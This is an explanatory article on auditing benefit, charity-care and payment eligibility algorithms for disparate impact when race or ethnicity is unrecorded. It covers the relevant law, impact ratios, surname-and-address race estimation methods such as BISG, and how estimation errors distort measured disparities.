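# Auditing financial eligibility algorithms for disparate impact without access to protected attributes

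## What is being audited, and why is race or ethnicity missing from the records?

Governments, hospitals and colleges use algorithms to help decide who gets aid, who has to pay, and whose claim an official should look at more closely. An eligibility algorithm is any rule set, score or AI model that screens people for one of these purposes. An auditor checks one for disparate impact by measuring whether it burdens one racial, ethnic or other legally protected group more than another, and then asking whether the institution has a good enough reason for the difference. Simple counting would be enough to measure the difference if the auditor knew each person's race or ethnicity, but these institutions usually keep no usable record of it.

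The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) runs a typical system. People who have just claimed Universal Credit, the main British benefit for people with little or no income, can ask for an advance to cover bills until their first payment arrives. *Universal Credit Advances Model*, DWP's entry in a public register of government algorithms, describes a machine-learning classifier that estimates the probability that a request is fraudulent. High-scoring requests go to an employee, who approves or declines them without seeing the score or any sign that a model picked them. Suppose a claimant suspects that the model picks people of her ethnicity more often. An auditor testing this would find her name, address, date of birth and income in the file, but the ethnicity field would be blank or marked "prefer not to say".

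DWP also has no figure for ethnicity. *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), its fairness assessment of a year's requests up to March 2025, covers only one protected attribute (a trait, such as race, sex or disability, on which the law forbids discrimination), which is age. DWP can work out age from the date of birth. The department also compared nationalities and found that the model referred non-UK nationals 2.27 times as often as UK nationals. Employees then declined the referred requests of both groups at about the same rate, so the share of requests that the model stopped and an employee then approved was also at least 2.27 times as high among non-UK nationals. DWP does not count nationality as a protected characteristic, although section 9 of the Equality Act 2010 defines race to include nationality.

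### Three kinds of decision

Picking requests to check is one of three decisions that eligibility algorithms feed into, and a mistake does different damage in each.

Hospitals use "presumptive eligibility" to grant financial assistance based on data they already hold or buy, without requiring a full application. The American Hospital Association's *Presumptive Eligibility* describes this as a growing trend. In HFMA's *Q&A* (2025), an interview from a trade association for hospital finance staff, a manager at Trinity Health's billing partner explained that the US hospital chain scores all its patients for charity care, and that its vendor uses address, ZIP code and credit history. The manager acknowledged that the score is imperfect, since an adult who lives with parents can look richer or poorer than they are. A poor patient whom the score misses gets a bill and has to know to submit an application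 for aid.

Other systems set or collect a payment. Kenya requires informal workers to pay 2.75 percent of their income for public health insurance, but few of them have income records. Its Social Health Authority therefore predicts household income from 43 variables, such as roofing material and toilet type. The investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports rebuilt the model from the survey data and the formula that the authority disclosed. It found that the model overestimated the incomes of 80 percent of the poorest households, which would therefore pay too much. The authority did not release the model's weights, so the rebuilt model may differ from the original. Nyambura (2026), in *SHA defends means-testing tool amid scrutiny over healthcare premiums*, reported that the authority maintains its tool is equitable and protects low-income households.

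Other systems, like DWP's, choose whom to check. Michigan has begun to run food aid cases through an AI case reader before paying benefits, and staff decide what to do about the discrepancies it flags. A state official told senators in March 2026 that the tool had done 17,500 reviews in three months, according to Michigan Public's *ACLU of Michigan questions use of AI in assessing SNAP payments* (2026). The state has a financial motive to reduce payment errors, because a 2025 federal law will make states with high error rates cover part of the cost of food aid. Michigan Advance's *Michigan's use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns* (2026) notes that the error rate leaves out people whom a state wrongly rejects. Tuning a tool to lower that rate would not help it find them. Michigan's 2013 unemployment system set a bad precedent by treating data discrepancies as fraud. The state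 auditor later reviewed 22,000 of its fraud cases and found no fraud in 93 percent of them.

The technology ranges from simple rules to language models. For a decade, the Dutch student finance agency used a three-variable rule to choose which grant holders to check, for which the government apologised in 2024. Kenya's tool is a linear regression. Michigan's case reader runs on Vertex AI, a Google platform for generative AI and machine learning, though the state says it does not process cases with public-facing generative AI. New Hampshire is working with Google's language model Gemini on the intake of unemployment claims, according to Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* (2026). Nevada and West Virginia also use AI to analyse food aid cases, according to Blake's *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift*. The technology hardly matters for a first comparison of outcomes,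 because an auditor can make one without the code, using the list of decisions and the group each person belongs to.

### The legal test

Discrimination law distinguishes disparate treatment from disparate impact. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected attribute. Kenya's formula takes the gender of the household head as an input. If a US lender's model did the same, that would be disparate treatment on its face, and no statistics would be needed to show it. Disparate impact occurs when a neutral rule burdens one protected group more than others without sufficient justification, and it can be established without proving intent.

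The US doctrine goes back to *Griggs v. Duke Power Company*, which the Supreme Court decided in 1971. A North Carolina power company required a high school diploma and two aptitude tests for every job above its lowest tier. Neither requirement had anything to do with the work, and Black applicants, after decades of unequal schooling, met them far less often than white applicants did. The court ruled unanimously that the ban on employment discrimination covers practices "fair in form, but discriminatory in operation". Chiraag Bains, a civil rights lawyer who served in the Biden White House, sets out the three steps that later cases settled on:

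1. **Disparity.** The challenger shows with statistics that the practice does more harm to people who share a protected attribute. In employment the right comparison is with people qualified and available for the job, so figures for the general population won't do. The gap must also be statistically significant, which usually means a chance of less than 5 percent that it arose by accident.
2. **Justification.** The defendant proves that the practice is necessary to serve a valid interest.
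3. **Less discriminatory alternative.** The challenger can still win by showing that another practice would serve that interest with a smaller disparity.

DWP's model operates under British law, but it shows how the steps apply to a benefits case. The 2.27 ratio would be evidence at step one. Most of the department's defence would fall under step two: the model finds fraudulent requests 2.9 times as often as a random sample does, and when it stops someone whom an employee then clears, that person typically waits one extra day. Step three would be to determine whether a different model could catch as much fraud while stopping fewer foreign nationals. DWP has promised to retrain the model to reduce the gaps, but says nobody yet knows whether a fraud model can be free of them.

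In US lending, the disparate impact test applies under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) and the Fair Housing Act. For aid, the nearest equivalent is Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which governs programmes that receive federal money. The federal government has been abandoning disparate impact since April 2025, but the statutes remain in force.

European law calls disparate impact indirect discrimination. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) explains that an institution can justify it by showing that it pursues a legitimate aim and that its means are appropriate and necessary. One of the paper's examples is a Spanish pension rule that disadvantaged part-time workers. The rule did not mention sex, but more than 80 percent of part-time workers in Spain were women, and the EU's highest court found indirect discrimination.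 The European test has no separate step for alternatives, but the necessity requirement largely covers them, because a harsh method is hard to call necessary when a milder one would achieve the same aim.

### Disparity and adverse impact ratio

Two numbers usually carry step one. The disparity is the difference between two groups' average outcomes, in percentage points. Chen, Kallus and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness Under Unawareness*, write it as δ = μ(a) − μ(b), where μ(a) is the share of the advantaged group that gets the favourable outcome and μ(b) is the same share for the disadvantaged group. The adverse impact ratio divides one group's rate of the favourable outcome by the other's. Here are both for two invented programmes, with 1,000 people in each group:

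| Favourable outcome | Group A | Group B | Disparity | Adverse impact ratio (B ÷ A) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aid approved | 600 (60%) | 450 (45%) | 15 points | 0.75 |
| Claim paid without a check | 980 (98%) | 955 (95.5%) | 2.5 points | 0.97 |

Under the four-fifths rule, a common rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.80 is a warning sign. The first programme fails this test and the second passes easily. But in the second programme, 45 people in group B were checked, against 20 in group A, so group B did 2.25 times as badly on that measure. Both results are correct. They differ because nearly everyone gets the good outcome when the bad one is rare, so the ratio of good outcomes stays close to 1 even if one group gets the bad outcome much more often.

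DWP calculates its ratios on the unfavourable outcome, being referred, and calls any ratio outside the range 0.80 to 1.25 notable. If it used the favourable outcome, not being referred, the same gap between nationalities would pass the four-fifths rule so long as the model referred fewer than about 13 percent of UK nationals' requests. Ratios can also overstate a disparity. DWP found that the model referred people aged 66 and over at 49 times the rate of those aged 35 to 44, but the older group made up 0.1 percent of the data, and the department rightly advises caution.

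### Why the attribute is missing

All of this assumes that the auditor can sort people into groups. There are four common reasons why that fails.

US law generally bars credit card and auto lenders from asking applicants their race, even though these lenders have to show that they do not discriminate by race. A narrow exception allows voluntary questions whose answers are used only to check compliance. Mortgage lenders, by contrast, must report data on individual loans under the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act of 1975 so that regulators and the public can look for discriminatory patterns.

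Other institutions never collected the information. US tax returns have no question about race, so researchers studying audits of people who claimed tax credits had to estimate it. Chen and colleagues describe health plans that could ask new members about race and ethnicity but had no way to get this information for existing ones. A programme that starts asking now still can't group years of past decisions by race or ethnicity.

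Privacy law is the main obstacle in Europe. Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation restricts the collection of data on ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation. The EU's AI Act may allow an exception when processing such data is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, but Holstege and colleagues consider the interaction between the two laws legally unsettled.

Finally, some people decline to answer. Universal Credit claimants get optional equality questions, and DWP analyses a characteristic only if at least 70 percent of the relevant claimants have given a usable answer. The threshold has a sound statistical purpose, because if people who answer differ from people who don't, the measured gap partly reflects who filled in the form. But too few of the claimants the model flagged had given a usable answer about ethnicity, so DWP has no ethnicity figures for the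 people an auditor would most want to know about.

Nationality is a poor substitute for ethnicity. Big Brother Watch's *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions' Rights at Risk* describes it as a proxy, meaning recorded information that stands in for an unrecorded attribute. DWP's published assessment rejects that use, and on this point the department has the better argument, because many British citizens belong to ethnic minorities and many foreign claimants are white Europeans. The nationality gap is a reason to look for an ethnic one, but it can't show whether an ethnic gap exists or how large it is.

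### Why leaving race out does not remove the gap

Institutions often reply that their model does not use the protected attribute, but this is weak evidence that outcomes do not differ between groups. In August 2026 the Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), which protects EU citizens' rights in the UK, closed an inquiry into the advances model. The IMA reported in *DWP's fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026) that classified material had satisfied it that nationality, "or similar", is not a risk factor in the model. This does not strictly contradict the 2.27 ratio, which covers an earlier period and all foreign nationals, including those from outside the EU.

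An example from Chen and colleagues shows how a lender can produce a disparity without using race. A town has a rich neighbourhood and a poor one. Of 100 applicants from group A, 70 live in the rich neighbourhood, and of 100 from group B, 30 do. The lender approves everyone with a high income and refuses everyone with a low one. It approves 70 percent of group A and 30 percent of group B because more applicants in group A have high incomes. This is a disparity of 40 points and an adverse impact ratio of 0.43. The three variables in the Dutch rule (type of education, age, and distance from the parents' home) worked in the same way as income.

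The lender in the example may still be acting legally, since income affects the likelihood of repayment and could justify the rule at step two. That defence does not apply as easily to aid, where a low income is normally a reason to approve the applicant.

Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, vendors and regulators for *The Fair Lending Model*, a study of how US financial institutions test for discrimination. Many lenders check whether each variable has an intuitive link to creditworthiness and how closely it correlates with a protected attribute, and some sort variables into green, yellow and red lists. These reviews mainly guard against disparate treatment. Several variables that each look harmless can together produce a large disparity, so lenders also test the outcomes of their riskiest models.

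### Three tools from lending

US lenders have faced this problem for nearly fifty years. Black and colleagues found designated fair lending teams at all the regulated institutions their interviewees described, though methods varied widely. An auditor of aid or payment decisions could in principle adopt three of the tools that lenders and their regulators use.

The first is an estimate of race from names and addresses. The standard method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), gives each person a probability of belonging to each racial or ethnic group, and auditors use it in step one to measure the disparity. US regulators relied on it in a case that cost a large auto lender $98 million.

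Lenders must also give reasons when they refuse someone, usually as standard phrases called reason codes, such as "income insufficient". These are relevant to step two, the justification, because they indicate which factors led to a refusal and whether those factors relate to the purpose of the decision. But the link is loose, because one applicant's reasons don't show how a whole group fared.

Step three uses a search for a less discriminatory alternative (LDA), another model or rule that does the job about as well with a smaller disparity. An analyst builds variants of a model and compares their accuracy and the gap each produces between groups. This comparison requires knowing or estimating who belongs to which group, so when the records omit race or ethnicity, this search also depends on surnames and addresses.

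## How is race estimated from a name and an address?

Names and addresses both give clues to race in the United States. In the 2020 census, 91 percent of people with the surname Garcia reported that they were Hispanic, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Most Common First Names and Last Names in the 2020 Census* (2026). An address is a clue because many neighbourhoods are still segregated. BISG combines the two. Health researchers developed it for patient records that lacked race, and lenders and regulators later adopted it. The US consumer finance regulator described financial institutions using surnames and places of residence in this way to check loans other than mortgages (CFPB, 2014).

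BISG gives a probability for each of six groups: white, Black, Hispanic, Asian or Pacific Islander, Native American, and multiracial. Hispanic people of any race form one group, and the other five exclude them.

### The formula

The method needs two census tables. The first gives the racial mix of people with each surname. Its 2020 edition, released in April 2026, covers the roughly 156,600 surnames that at least 100 people share. The Journal's *Asian surnames have been the fastest growing in the U.S* reports 7.8 million different surnames in that census, so the table omits 98 percent of them, but most of those are very rare and the table still covers 90 percent of the population. The second table gives the racial mix of each area, which can be a ZIP code, a census tract (a neighbourhood of a few thousand people) or a census block (often a single city block).

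Write P(r | s, g) for the probability that someone with surname s who lives in area g belongs to group r. The surname table supplies a starting point, P(r | s). Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence, then brings in the address. It multiplies the starting point by the chance that a member of group r with that surname would live in area g:

P(r | s, g) ∝ P(r | s) × P(g | r, s)

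The sign ∝ means that the results still need scaling so that they add up to 1 across the groups. No public table supplies the last term, because it would have to break down race by surname and area at once. BISG gets round this by assuming that surname and place are independent among people of the same race. The last term then becomes P(g | r), the share of the group's members who live in the area. Bayes' rule turns this into P(r | g) × P(g) ÷ P(r), and P(g) cancels because it is the same for every group. The result is the BISG formula:

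P(r | s, g) ∝ P(r | s) × P(r | g) ÷ P(r)

So BISG takes the surname's racial mix and adjusts it by how over-represented each group is in the area compared with the nation. Here is an invented example with two groups, in which the same surname appears in two different areas:

| | Black | Not Black |
|---|---|---|
| People with this surname | 55% | 45% |
| Nation | 12% | 88% |
| **Area 1** | 20% | 80% |
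| Surname × area ÷ nation | 0.917 | 0.409 |
| Probability | **0.69** | 0.31 |
| **Area 2** | 2% | 98% |
| Surname × area ÷ nation | 0.092 | 0.501 |
| Probability | **0.15** | 0.85 |

The surname alone would give a 0.55 probability of being Black. The address raises this to 0.69 in one area and lowers it to 0.15 in the other, which is nearly all white, so a Black person with this surname who lives there counts mostly as not Black. The probability stays higher when the surname is more distinctive. Someone named Garcia in an area that is 2 percent Hispanic still has about a 0.47 probability of being Hispanic.

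The independence assumption fails when a broad group contains communities that have different surnames and live in different neighbourhoods. Greengard and Gelman (2024), in *An improved BISG for inferring race from surname and geolocation*, compare Fort Lee, New Jersey, where Korean surnames are common, with nearby Manhattan, where an Asian surname is much more likely to be Chinese. They built the BISG tables from Florida's voter roll, on which people state their own race, and then applied the formula to the same voters. Because the tables were exact, any error had to come from the assumption. BISG underestimated the number of Hispanic voters in 88 percent of counties, and by at least a quarter in nearly half of them.

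### Adding the first name

Many Black and white Americans share surnames, but their first names often differ, as *Can We Trust Race Prediction?* (2023) points out. Bayesian Improved First Name Surname Geocoding (BIFSG) therefore adds a third clue, the racial mix P(r | f) of people with first name f:

P(r | f, s, g) ∝ P(r | s) × P(r | g) × P(r | f) ÷ P(r)²

If 40 percent of people with the first name are Black, the estimated probability that the person in area 2 is Black rises from 0.15 to 0.47. Using the first name requires a stronger assumption, that first name, surname and area are all independent among people of the same race. This is especially doubtful for Asian Americans, since Korean first names tend to go with Korean surnames.

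For years, the weak point was the first-name data. *Demographic aspects of first names* (Tzioumis, 2018) lists 4,250 names from mortgage applications, one of the few sources that record race. Mortgage applicants don't represent people with low incomes well, which is a problem when auditing aid meant for them. Most Black applicants also had first names shared mainly by people of other races, with Black people making up less than 20 percent of those with the name. Such a name is still useful evidence that someone is Black if that percentage is higher than the Black share of all applicants. *Race and ethnicity data for first, middle, and surnames* (Rosenman, Olivella and Imai, 2023) raised the number of first names to 136,000 by using voter files from six Southern states. The Census Bureau's 2020 tables, its first to include first names since 1990, list about 53,600 of them, covering 91 percent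 of the population.

### Repairing the tables

Census blocks give the most local detail, but many have no recorded residents of some racial groups. If the census counted no Hispanic residents in a block, the formula multiplies by zero and gives even someone named Gutiérrez a zero probability of being Hispanic. Imai, Olivella and Rosenman (2022), in *Addressing census data problems in race imputation*, compared the 2010 census with the files of about 38 million voters in the six Southern states. A fifth of Asian voters lived in blocks where the census had recorded no Asian residents. Some had probably moved in after the census. The census also misses people, and the Census Bureau may deliberately add small errors to protect privacy.

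Their correction, fBISG, treats the census counts as imperfect measurements. It adds one to each group's count in every block and also draws on its estimates for other people in the file who live there, so no group starts from zero. They combined this with extra surnames, first names and middle names from the voter files, leaving out the state they were testing each time. To score the methods, they put each voter in the most probable group and compared that with the voter's own answer. The table shows the share of each group that ended up in the wrong one:

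| Voter's own answer | Standard BISG | fBISG with all names |
|---|---|---|
| White | 9.0% | 6.8% |
| Black | 27.5% | 17.8% |
| Hispanic | 19.4% | 11.8% |
| Asian | 49.9% | 30.3% |
| Other | 95.2% | 91.8% |

Rare surnames cause a different problem. When a surname is not in the table, standard software substitutes the national racial mix, which cancels out of the formula, so the estimate depends only on the address. *Using Embedding Models to Improve Probabilistic Race Prediction* (Dasanaike and Imai, 2026) found that Hispanic people made up 31 percent of voters with unlisted surnames in Florida and North Carolina, but only 10 percent of other voters. Some of the unlisted names are double surnames, such as Martinez-Vega.

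For people with unlisted surnames, a text embedding model turns each name into a list of 1,024 numbers, so that similar names get similar numbers. A neural network then predicts race from those numbers. The best version uses the first, middle and last names together and was trained on data from two million voters in four Southern states other than North Carolina. Among North Carolina voters with unlisted surnames, it cut the average error in a tract's estimated Hispanic share from 12.2 to 3.0 percentage points, and in its Black share from 10.0 to 5.3. The error for Native Americans did not fall. Across all voters, the error in the Black share fell only from 7.9 to 7.5 points, because the method doesn't change the estimates for people with listed surnames.

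Greengard and Gelman addressed the independence assumption itself with raking, which adjusts estimates until they match known totals. Suppose BISG estimates 900,000 Hispanic voters in a state where a survey implies 1 million. Raking scales up all the Hispanic estimates, then rescales the estimates for every racial group within each combination of surname and county so that they add up to the number of such voters on the roll. It repeats the two steps until both sets of totals fit. This cut the mean absolute error from 10 to 4 percent in Florida and from 7 to 3 percent in North Carolina. An auditor of an aid programme could do the same only with a good outside estimate of the applicants' racial mix.

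### Machine-learned predictors and language models

A model can also learn from voter files how to weight names and locations. Decter-Frain (2022), in *How should we proxy for race/ethnicity?*, tested this on 26 million voter records from California, Florida, Georgia and North Carolina, training on three states and testing on the fourth each time. With only surnames and census blocks, the learned models were sometimes more accurate than BISG and sometimes less. Adding first and middle names made them consistently better than BISG at classifying individuals, but no better overall at estimating the racial mix of an area. BISG underestimated the Black share of voters in the three Southern states and overestimated it in California, so an auditor can't use the bias measured in one place to correct estimates in another.

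*Imputing Race* (Albright and Gamboa-Arbelaez, 2026), the broadest recent test, compared seven methods on 267,212 loans from the Paycheck Protection Program, a pandemic scheme for small businesses, whose borrowers had reported their race. BIFSG was the best at classifying individuals overall, ahead of the Zest Race Predictor, a machine-learning tool trained on voter files. But the surname table alone did best for Hispanic and Asian borrowers, for whom adding the address made the results worse. This may be partly because the loan files had business addresses. Every method counted too many white borrowers and too few Black ones. NamePrism, a machine-learning tool built to guess nationality from names worldwide, estimated that 83 percent of borrowers were white and 3 percent were Black, when the true figures were 56 and 24 percent. No method was best on every measure, and some reversed the direction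 of gaps between groups.

Researchers have also asked language models directly for a person's ethnicity, religious sect or caste. The answer is usually a single group, with no usable probability. *ℓBISG* (Chasalow, Dasanaike and Imai, 2026) instead uses Google's Gemini to list typical surnames for each group, and a second model to score how closely any other name resembles each list. These scores are not probabilities either. For example, Gemini's Asian list includes Lee, but most Florida voters named Lee are white or Black.

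To get probabilities, the method sorts similar names into clusters and looks at where they occur. Suppose a cluster accounts for 1 percent of names in areas without Asian residents and 3 percent in areas that are 20 percent Asian. If 1 percent of non-Asian residents have such names everywhere, then 11 percent of Asian residents must have them, because 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 11 = 3. In Florida and North Carolina, the method was about as accurate as ordinary BISG without using the census surname table. It also worked on the 1900 US census, which lists Chinese and Japanese people separately, and on Lebanon's voter registry, which records religious sect. It could be useful in countries such as Britain and Kenya, since tables of names by ethnicity rarely exist outside the United States.

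### Who is missed

Accuracy figures for BISG can look much better than the table of errors above. *Trends in medical debt in the United States by imputed borrower race*, a study of credit records, cites concordance statistics of 0.93 to 0.95 for the four largest groups. For Black borrowers, 0.93 means that if you pick one Black borrower and one non-Black borrower at random, BISG gives the Black borrower the higher probability of being Black 93 percent of the time. The statistic measures only how borrowers rank, so BISG can reach 0.93 and still put more than a quarter of Black voters in the wrong group. For example, it may well give a Black woman named Johnson in a white suburb a higher probability of being Black than it gives her neighbours, but still classify her as probably white.

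Black people with common surnames are the largest group at risk of being misclassified, because their estimates depend almost entirely on the address. Surnames are much more concentrated among Hispanic people than among white people. The ten most common cover 14.2 percent of Hispanic people and 4.4 percent of white people, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *List of Top 15 Last Names in the United States Has Changed* (2026). Tzioumis notes that estimates are less accurate for women because a surname can come from a spouse. If a woman hyphenates her name on marriage, her new surname may not be in the surname table.

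The estimates are least accurate for multiracial people and Native Americans. Commonly used software combines them into an "other" category, but "other" is rarely the most probable category for the people who belong to it. Estimated totals can nevertheless be too high. In Florida, BISG estimated more than twice as many Native American voters as there were.

The tables have no separate columns for some groups. The "Asian" column combines people of Chinese, Indian, Filipino and Vietnamese descent, whose incomes and neighbourhoods differ a great deal. Federal standards added a Middle Eastern and North African category in 2024, too late for the 2020 census, so an auditor using these tables could not discover that a programme treats Arab Americans badly.

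### Do national tables fit people who apply for aid?

Researchers have validated BIFSG on tax records, but most tests of these methods use voters or borrowers. People who apply for aid differ from both groups and from their own neighbours. For example, if area 1 has 800 white and 200 Black residents, and 5 percent of the white residents and 20 percent of the Black residents apply for a benefit, there are 40 applicants from each group. Half the applicants are then Black, compared with 20 percent of residents in the census table. For an applicant with the surname in the earlier example, BISG gives a probability of 0.69, but the right probability would be about 0.90.

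McCartan, Fisher and colleagues (*Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed*, 2024) recommend replacing the national racial mix with that of the population under study, if the analyst knows it. This helps if Black people are more likely than others to apply, wherever they live. It can overcorrect if the programme has many Black applicants mainly because it serves poor areas where many Black people live, since the address already accounts for that.

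A sample of applicants whose race is known can improve on estimates made from census counts alone. Kwegyir-Aggrey, Durvasula and colleagues (2024), in *Observing Context Improves Disparity Estimation when Race is Unobserved*, combine such a sample with the census counts for each area and use only the census where the sample has nobody. This improved estimates on home loan and voter data. But the sample has to resemble the other applicants, and people who volunteer their race may not. For that reason LinkedIn, which had self-reported race for about 6 percent of its US members, decided against relying on those answers alone.

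Income also affects the errors directly. Argyle and Barber (2024) showed that BISG's errors vary with the economic character of a neighbourhood. Dasanaike and Imai found the same pattern among voters with unlisted surnames, with the worst predictions for white people in the poorest tracts and for Black and Hispanic people in the richest. Their full-name model greatly reduced this pattern for these voters, but brought only modest gains for the nine in ten voters whose surnames are listed. For aid programmes, the errors for white people are the bigger worry, because these programmes serve poor white applicants in poor neighbourhoods.

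Applicants who have just moved or have no fixed address may have an old address, a relative's home or a shelter on file. An auditor can drop the address and use names alone, but this reduces accuracy more for some groups than for others. In the loan data, ZIP codes identified Black borrowers better than surnames did, while surnames worked better for Hispanic and Asian borrowers. An audit of a homelessness programme by surname would therefore be least accurate for Black applicants.

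### The objection to guessing someone's race

Many people think that only each person should say what race they are. US census-takers recorded race by looking at people until 1950, and self-identification has since become the standard for official statistics. On this view, inferring race from a surname is a step back towards the old practice. *IDEAL*, a paper from a New York collaboration on health data, describes BISG as useful for filling gaps but not as a replacement for asking people their race.

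LinkedIn faced this objection when it wanted to test its algorithms for racial bias. *Privacy-Preserving Race/Ethnicity Estimation for Algorithmic Bias Measurement in the U.S* (Badrinarayanan, Jain and colleagues, 2024) explains that LinkedIn did not want to assign a race to any member. The company uses BISG, but it calculates the probabilities only during a test, encrypts them and keeps only group totals. Members can opt out, and the estimates never affect how the system treats an individual.

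That is a reasonable answer for an audit if the analysts work with probabilities, but many don't. The medical debt study, for example, assigned each borrower to the most probable group and broke ties at random. If a benefits agency stored such labels in its case files, someone could also easily use them in decisions, which would be disparate treatment.

Assigning each person a single race also gives less accurate estimates of group shares than averaging the probabilities. When Chasalow and colleagues assigned each Florida voter the most probable race, they overestimated the white share by 5.8 percentage points and underestimated the Black share by 2.2. When they averaged the probabilities instead, they underestimated the white share by 1.4 points and the Black share by 0.8.

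## How wrong can an estimated disparity be, and can the error be bounded?

A method can classify most people's race correctly and still give a badly wrong estimate of a disparity. McCartan and colleagues showed this with a million North Carolina voters who had stated their own race. BISG put about 80 percent of them in the right group. But when the BISG probabilities were used to estimate how much more often Black voters register as Democrats than white voters do, a common method gave a gap of 24.1 percentage points, while the true gap was 54.6.

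The estimate was so far off because the errors in assigning race were related to the outcome. A Black voter with a common surname in a mostly white area counts mostly as white. If she is a registered Democrat, she raises the estimated Democratic share of white voters and narrows the estimated racial gap. In an audit of an aid programme, if the same woman were refused aid, she would lower the estimated approval rate of white applicants.

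### Thresholded and weighted estimators

Auditors usually estimate a disparity from group probabilities in one of two ways. A thresholded estimator assigns each person to a group if their probability of belonging to it passes a cut-off, drops everyone else, and compares the groups as if the labels were true. A weighted estimator counts each person in every group in proportion to their probability of belonging to it, so someone with a 0.69 probability of being Black counts as 0.69 of a Black applicant and 0.31 of a non-Black applicant.

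The earlier lender example from Chen and colleagues shows how much the choice of estimator matters. The lender approved everyone in the rich neighbourhood, where 70 percent of applicants belong to group A, and nobody in the poor one, where 30 percent do. The true disparity was 40 points. An auditor who knows only the addresses and uses a cut-off of 0.5 would count everyone in the rich neighbourhood as group A and everyone in the poor one as group B. The estimated approval rates would then be 100 and 0 percent, a disparity of 100 points. The weighted estimator gives 70 and 30 percent, which are the true rates.

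In their second example, the lender approves group B more often than group A at the same income level:

| | Group A | Group B | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rich neighbourhood (70 A, 30 B) | 70% | 80% | 73% |
| Poor neighbourhood (30 A, 70 B) | 20% | 30% | 27% |
| **Both** | **55%** | **45%** | **50%** |

Group B still does 10 points worse overall because more of its members live in the poor neighbourhood. The thresholded estimator compares the two neighbourhoods and gives 73 − 27 = 46 points. This time the weighted estimator is also wrong, giving about 18 points.

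Chen and colleagues derived a formula for the weighted estimator's error. Let M be 1 for members of a group and 0 for everyone else, let Y be 1 for a favourable outcome and 0 otherwise, and let Z be the information behind the probability, such as surname and address. In a large sample, the error in the group's estimated rate is:

−E[Cov(M, Y | Z)] ÷ P(M = 1)

The covariance measures whether members of the group do better or worse than other people with the same surname and address. The error is zero if they do equally well on average, as with the first lender, who treated neighbours alike. The weighted estimator understates the disparity if the disadvantaged group does worse than its neighbours, and overstates it if the group does better, as with the second lender.

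With two groups, the covariance at a given address is p(1 − p) × d, where p is the group's share of the people there and d is its approval rate minus that of its neighbours. For group A and the second lender, this is 0.7 × 0.3 × (−0.10) = −0.021 in both neighbourhoods. Dividing by group A's share of all applicants, 0.5, and changing the sign gives an error of 4.2 points, so group A's estimated approval rate is 59.2 percent instead of the true 55 percent.

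The thresholded estimator is harder to correct because differences both between and within neighbourhoods distort it. Chen and colleagues tested both estimators on about 17 million mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012, inferring race only from the racial mix of each census tract. The data were public and included applicants' race but not their surnames. The thresholded estimator overstated the gaps between white applicants and Black or Hispanic ones. The weighted estimator understated them, since most people lived in tracts where white applicants did better than their Black or Hispanic neighbours. Raising the cut-off from 0.5 to 0.9 excluded 63 percent of applicants instead of 6.5 percent and made the overstatement worse. But a low cut-off isn't a reliable fix, because it did better here only through two opposite errors partly cancelling out, and an auditor without race data can't tell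 whether that will happen elsewhere.

### The dispute over auto loans

The best-known legal use of BISG ran into this problem. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the US consumer finance regulator, used the method to support a case against Ally Bank over the prices minority borrowers paid for auto loans. The case ended in 2013 with a $98 million settlement (Kallus, Mao and Zhou, 2019, *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination*). Of that, $80 million was for borrowers.

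Related cases against auto lenders followed from 2014 to 2016, along with a political fight. Critics questioned whether estimates of race were reliable enough to support actions with such large legal and financial consequences, according to *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (Xin, Hooker and Huang, 2026). Two studies of mortgage data, by Baines and Courchane (2014) and Zhang (2016), strengthened the critics' argument. Both compared BISG with the race borrowers had reported and found that BISG overstated the gaps.

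Later evidence suggests that weighting by BISG probabilities can instead understate a disparity. A study of small-business loans found an approval gap of 1.4 points with this method, compared with 2.3 points when the researchers estimated race from images. *Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race* (Fisher, Lesnik and Schäfer, 2025) cites this difference as a sign of how much the weighted estimator can miss.

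It remains unclear whether Ally paid too much. The studies that found overstatement looked at mortgages, and Fisher and colleagues note that the CFPB's 2014 report on its method did not explain how the agency calculated a disparity from the probabilities. The critics had a strong argument against thresholding but had not shown that every estimate based on BISG is too high.

Lenders and regulators also put estimated race into regressions, which compare groups after adjusting for other factors. Xin and colleagues show that wrong labels mix members of each group into the other. Suppose an insurer charges Black customers $100 more than white ones. If 80 percent of the customers labelled Black are Black, and so are 5 percent of those labelled white, the estimated difference is 80 minus 5 percent of $100, or $75, provided the mistakes are unrelated to price. When Xin and colleagues linked North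 Carolina voters to the average car insurance premiums in their ZIP codes, the mistakes were related to price, and the estimated gaps could be too small or too large.

### One poor area

In the first lending example, the whole gap was between neighbourhoods, so the address captured it. But an auditor of an aid programme will often want to compare people in equal need, many of whom live in the same kind of place.

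Suppose 1,000 applicants from one poor area are all eligible for aid, 300 of them in group A and 700 in group B. The algorithm approves 90 percent of group A and 70 percent of group B, a 20-point disparity, and 76 percent of applicants overall. If the auditor knows only the address, every applicant counts as 0.3 of a member of group A and 0.7 of a member of group B. The weighted estimator then gives both groups an approval rate of 76 percent, for an estimated disparity of zero. The thresholded estimator, with a cut-off of 0.5, puts all 1,000 people in group B and leaves no one in group A to compare them with. Even a million applicants from this area would not correct either result.

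A comparison that is fairer in principle can remove the variation that the proxy depends on. Comparing only people with the same income has a similar effect, though usually a weaker one, because poor people live in more than one kind of neighbourhood.

Surnames bring back some of the variation. Suppose 400 of the applicants have surnames that give them a 0.6 probability of belonging to group A, and the other 600 have surnames that give them a probability of 0.1. The algorithm approves 82 percent of the first set and 72 percent of the second. The weighted estimator now gives approval rates of 80.0 percent for group A and 74.3 percent for group B, a disparity of 5.7 points. If the surnames were more distinctive, with a probability of 0.9 for 300 people and about 0.04 for the other 700, the estimated disparity would be 14.7 points.

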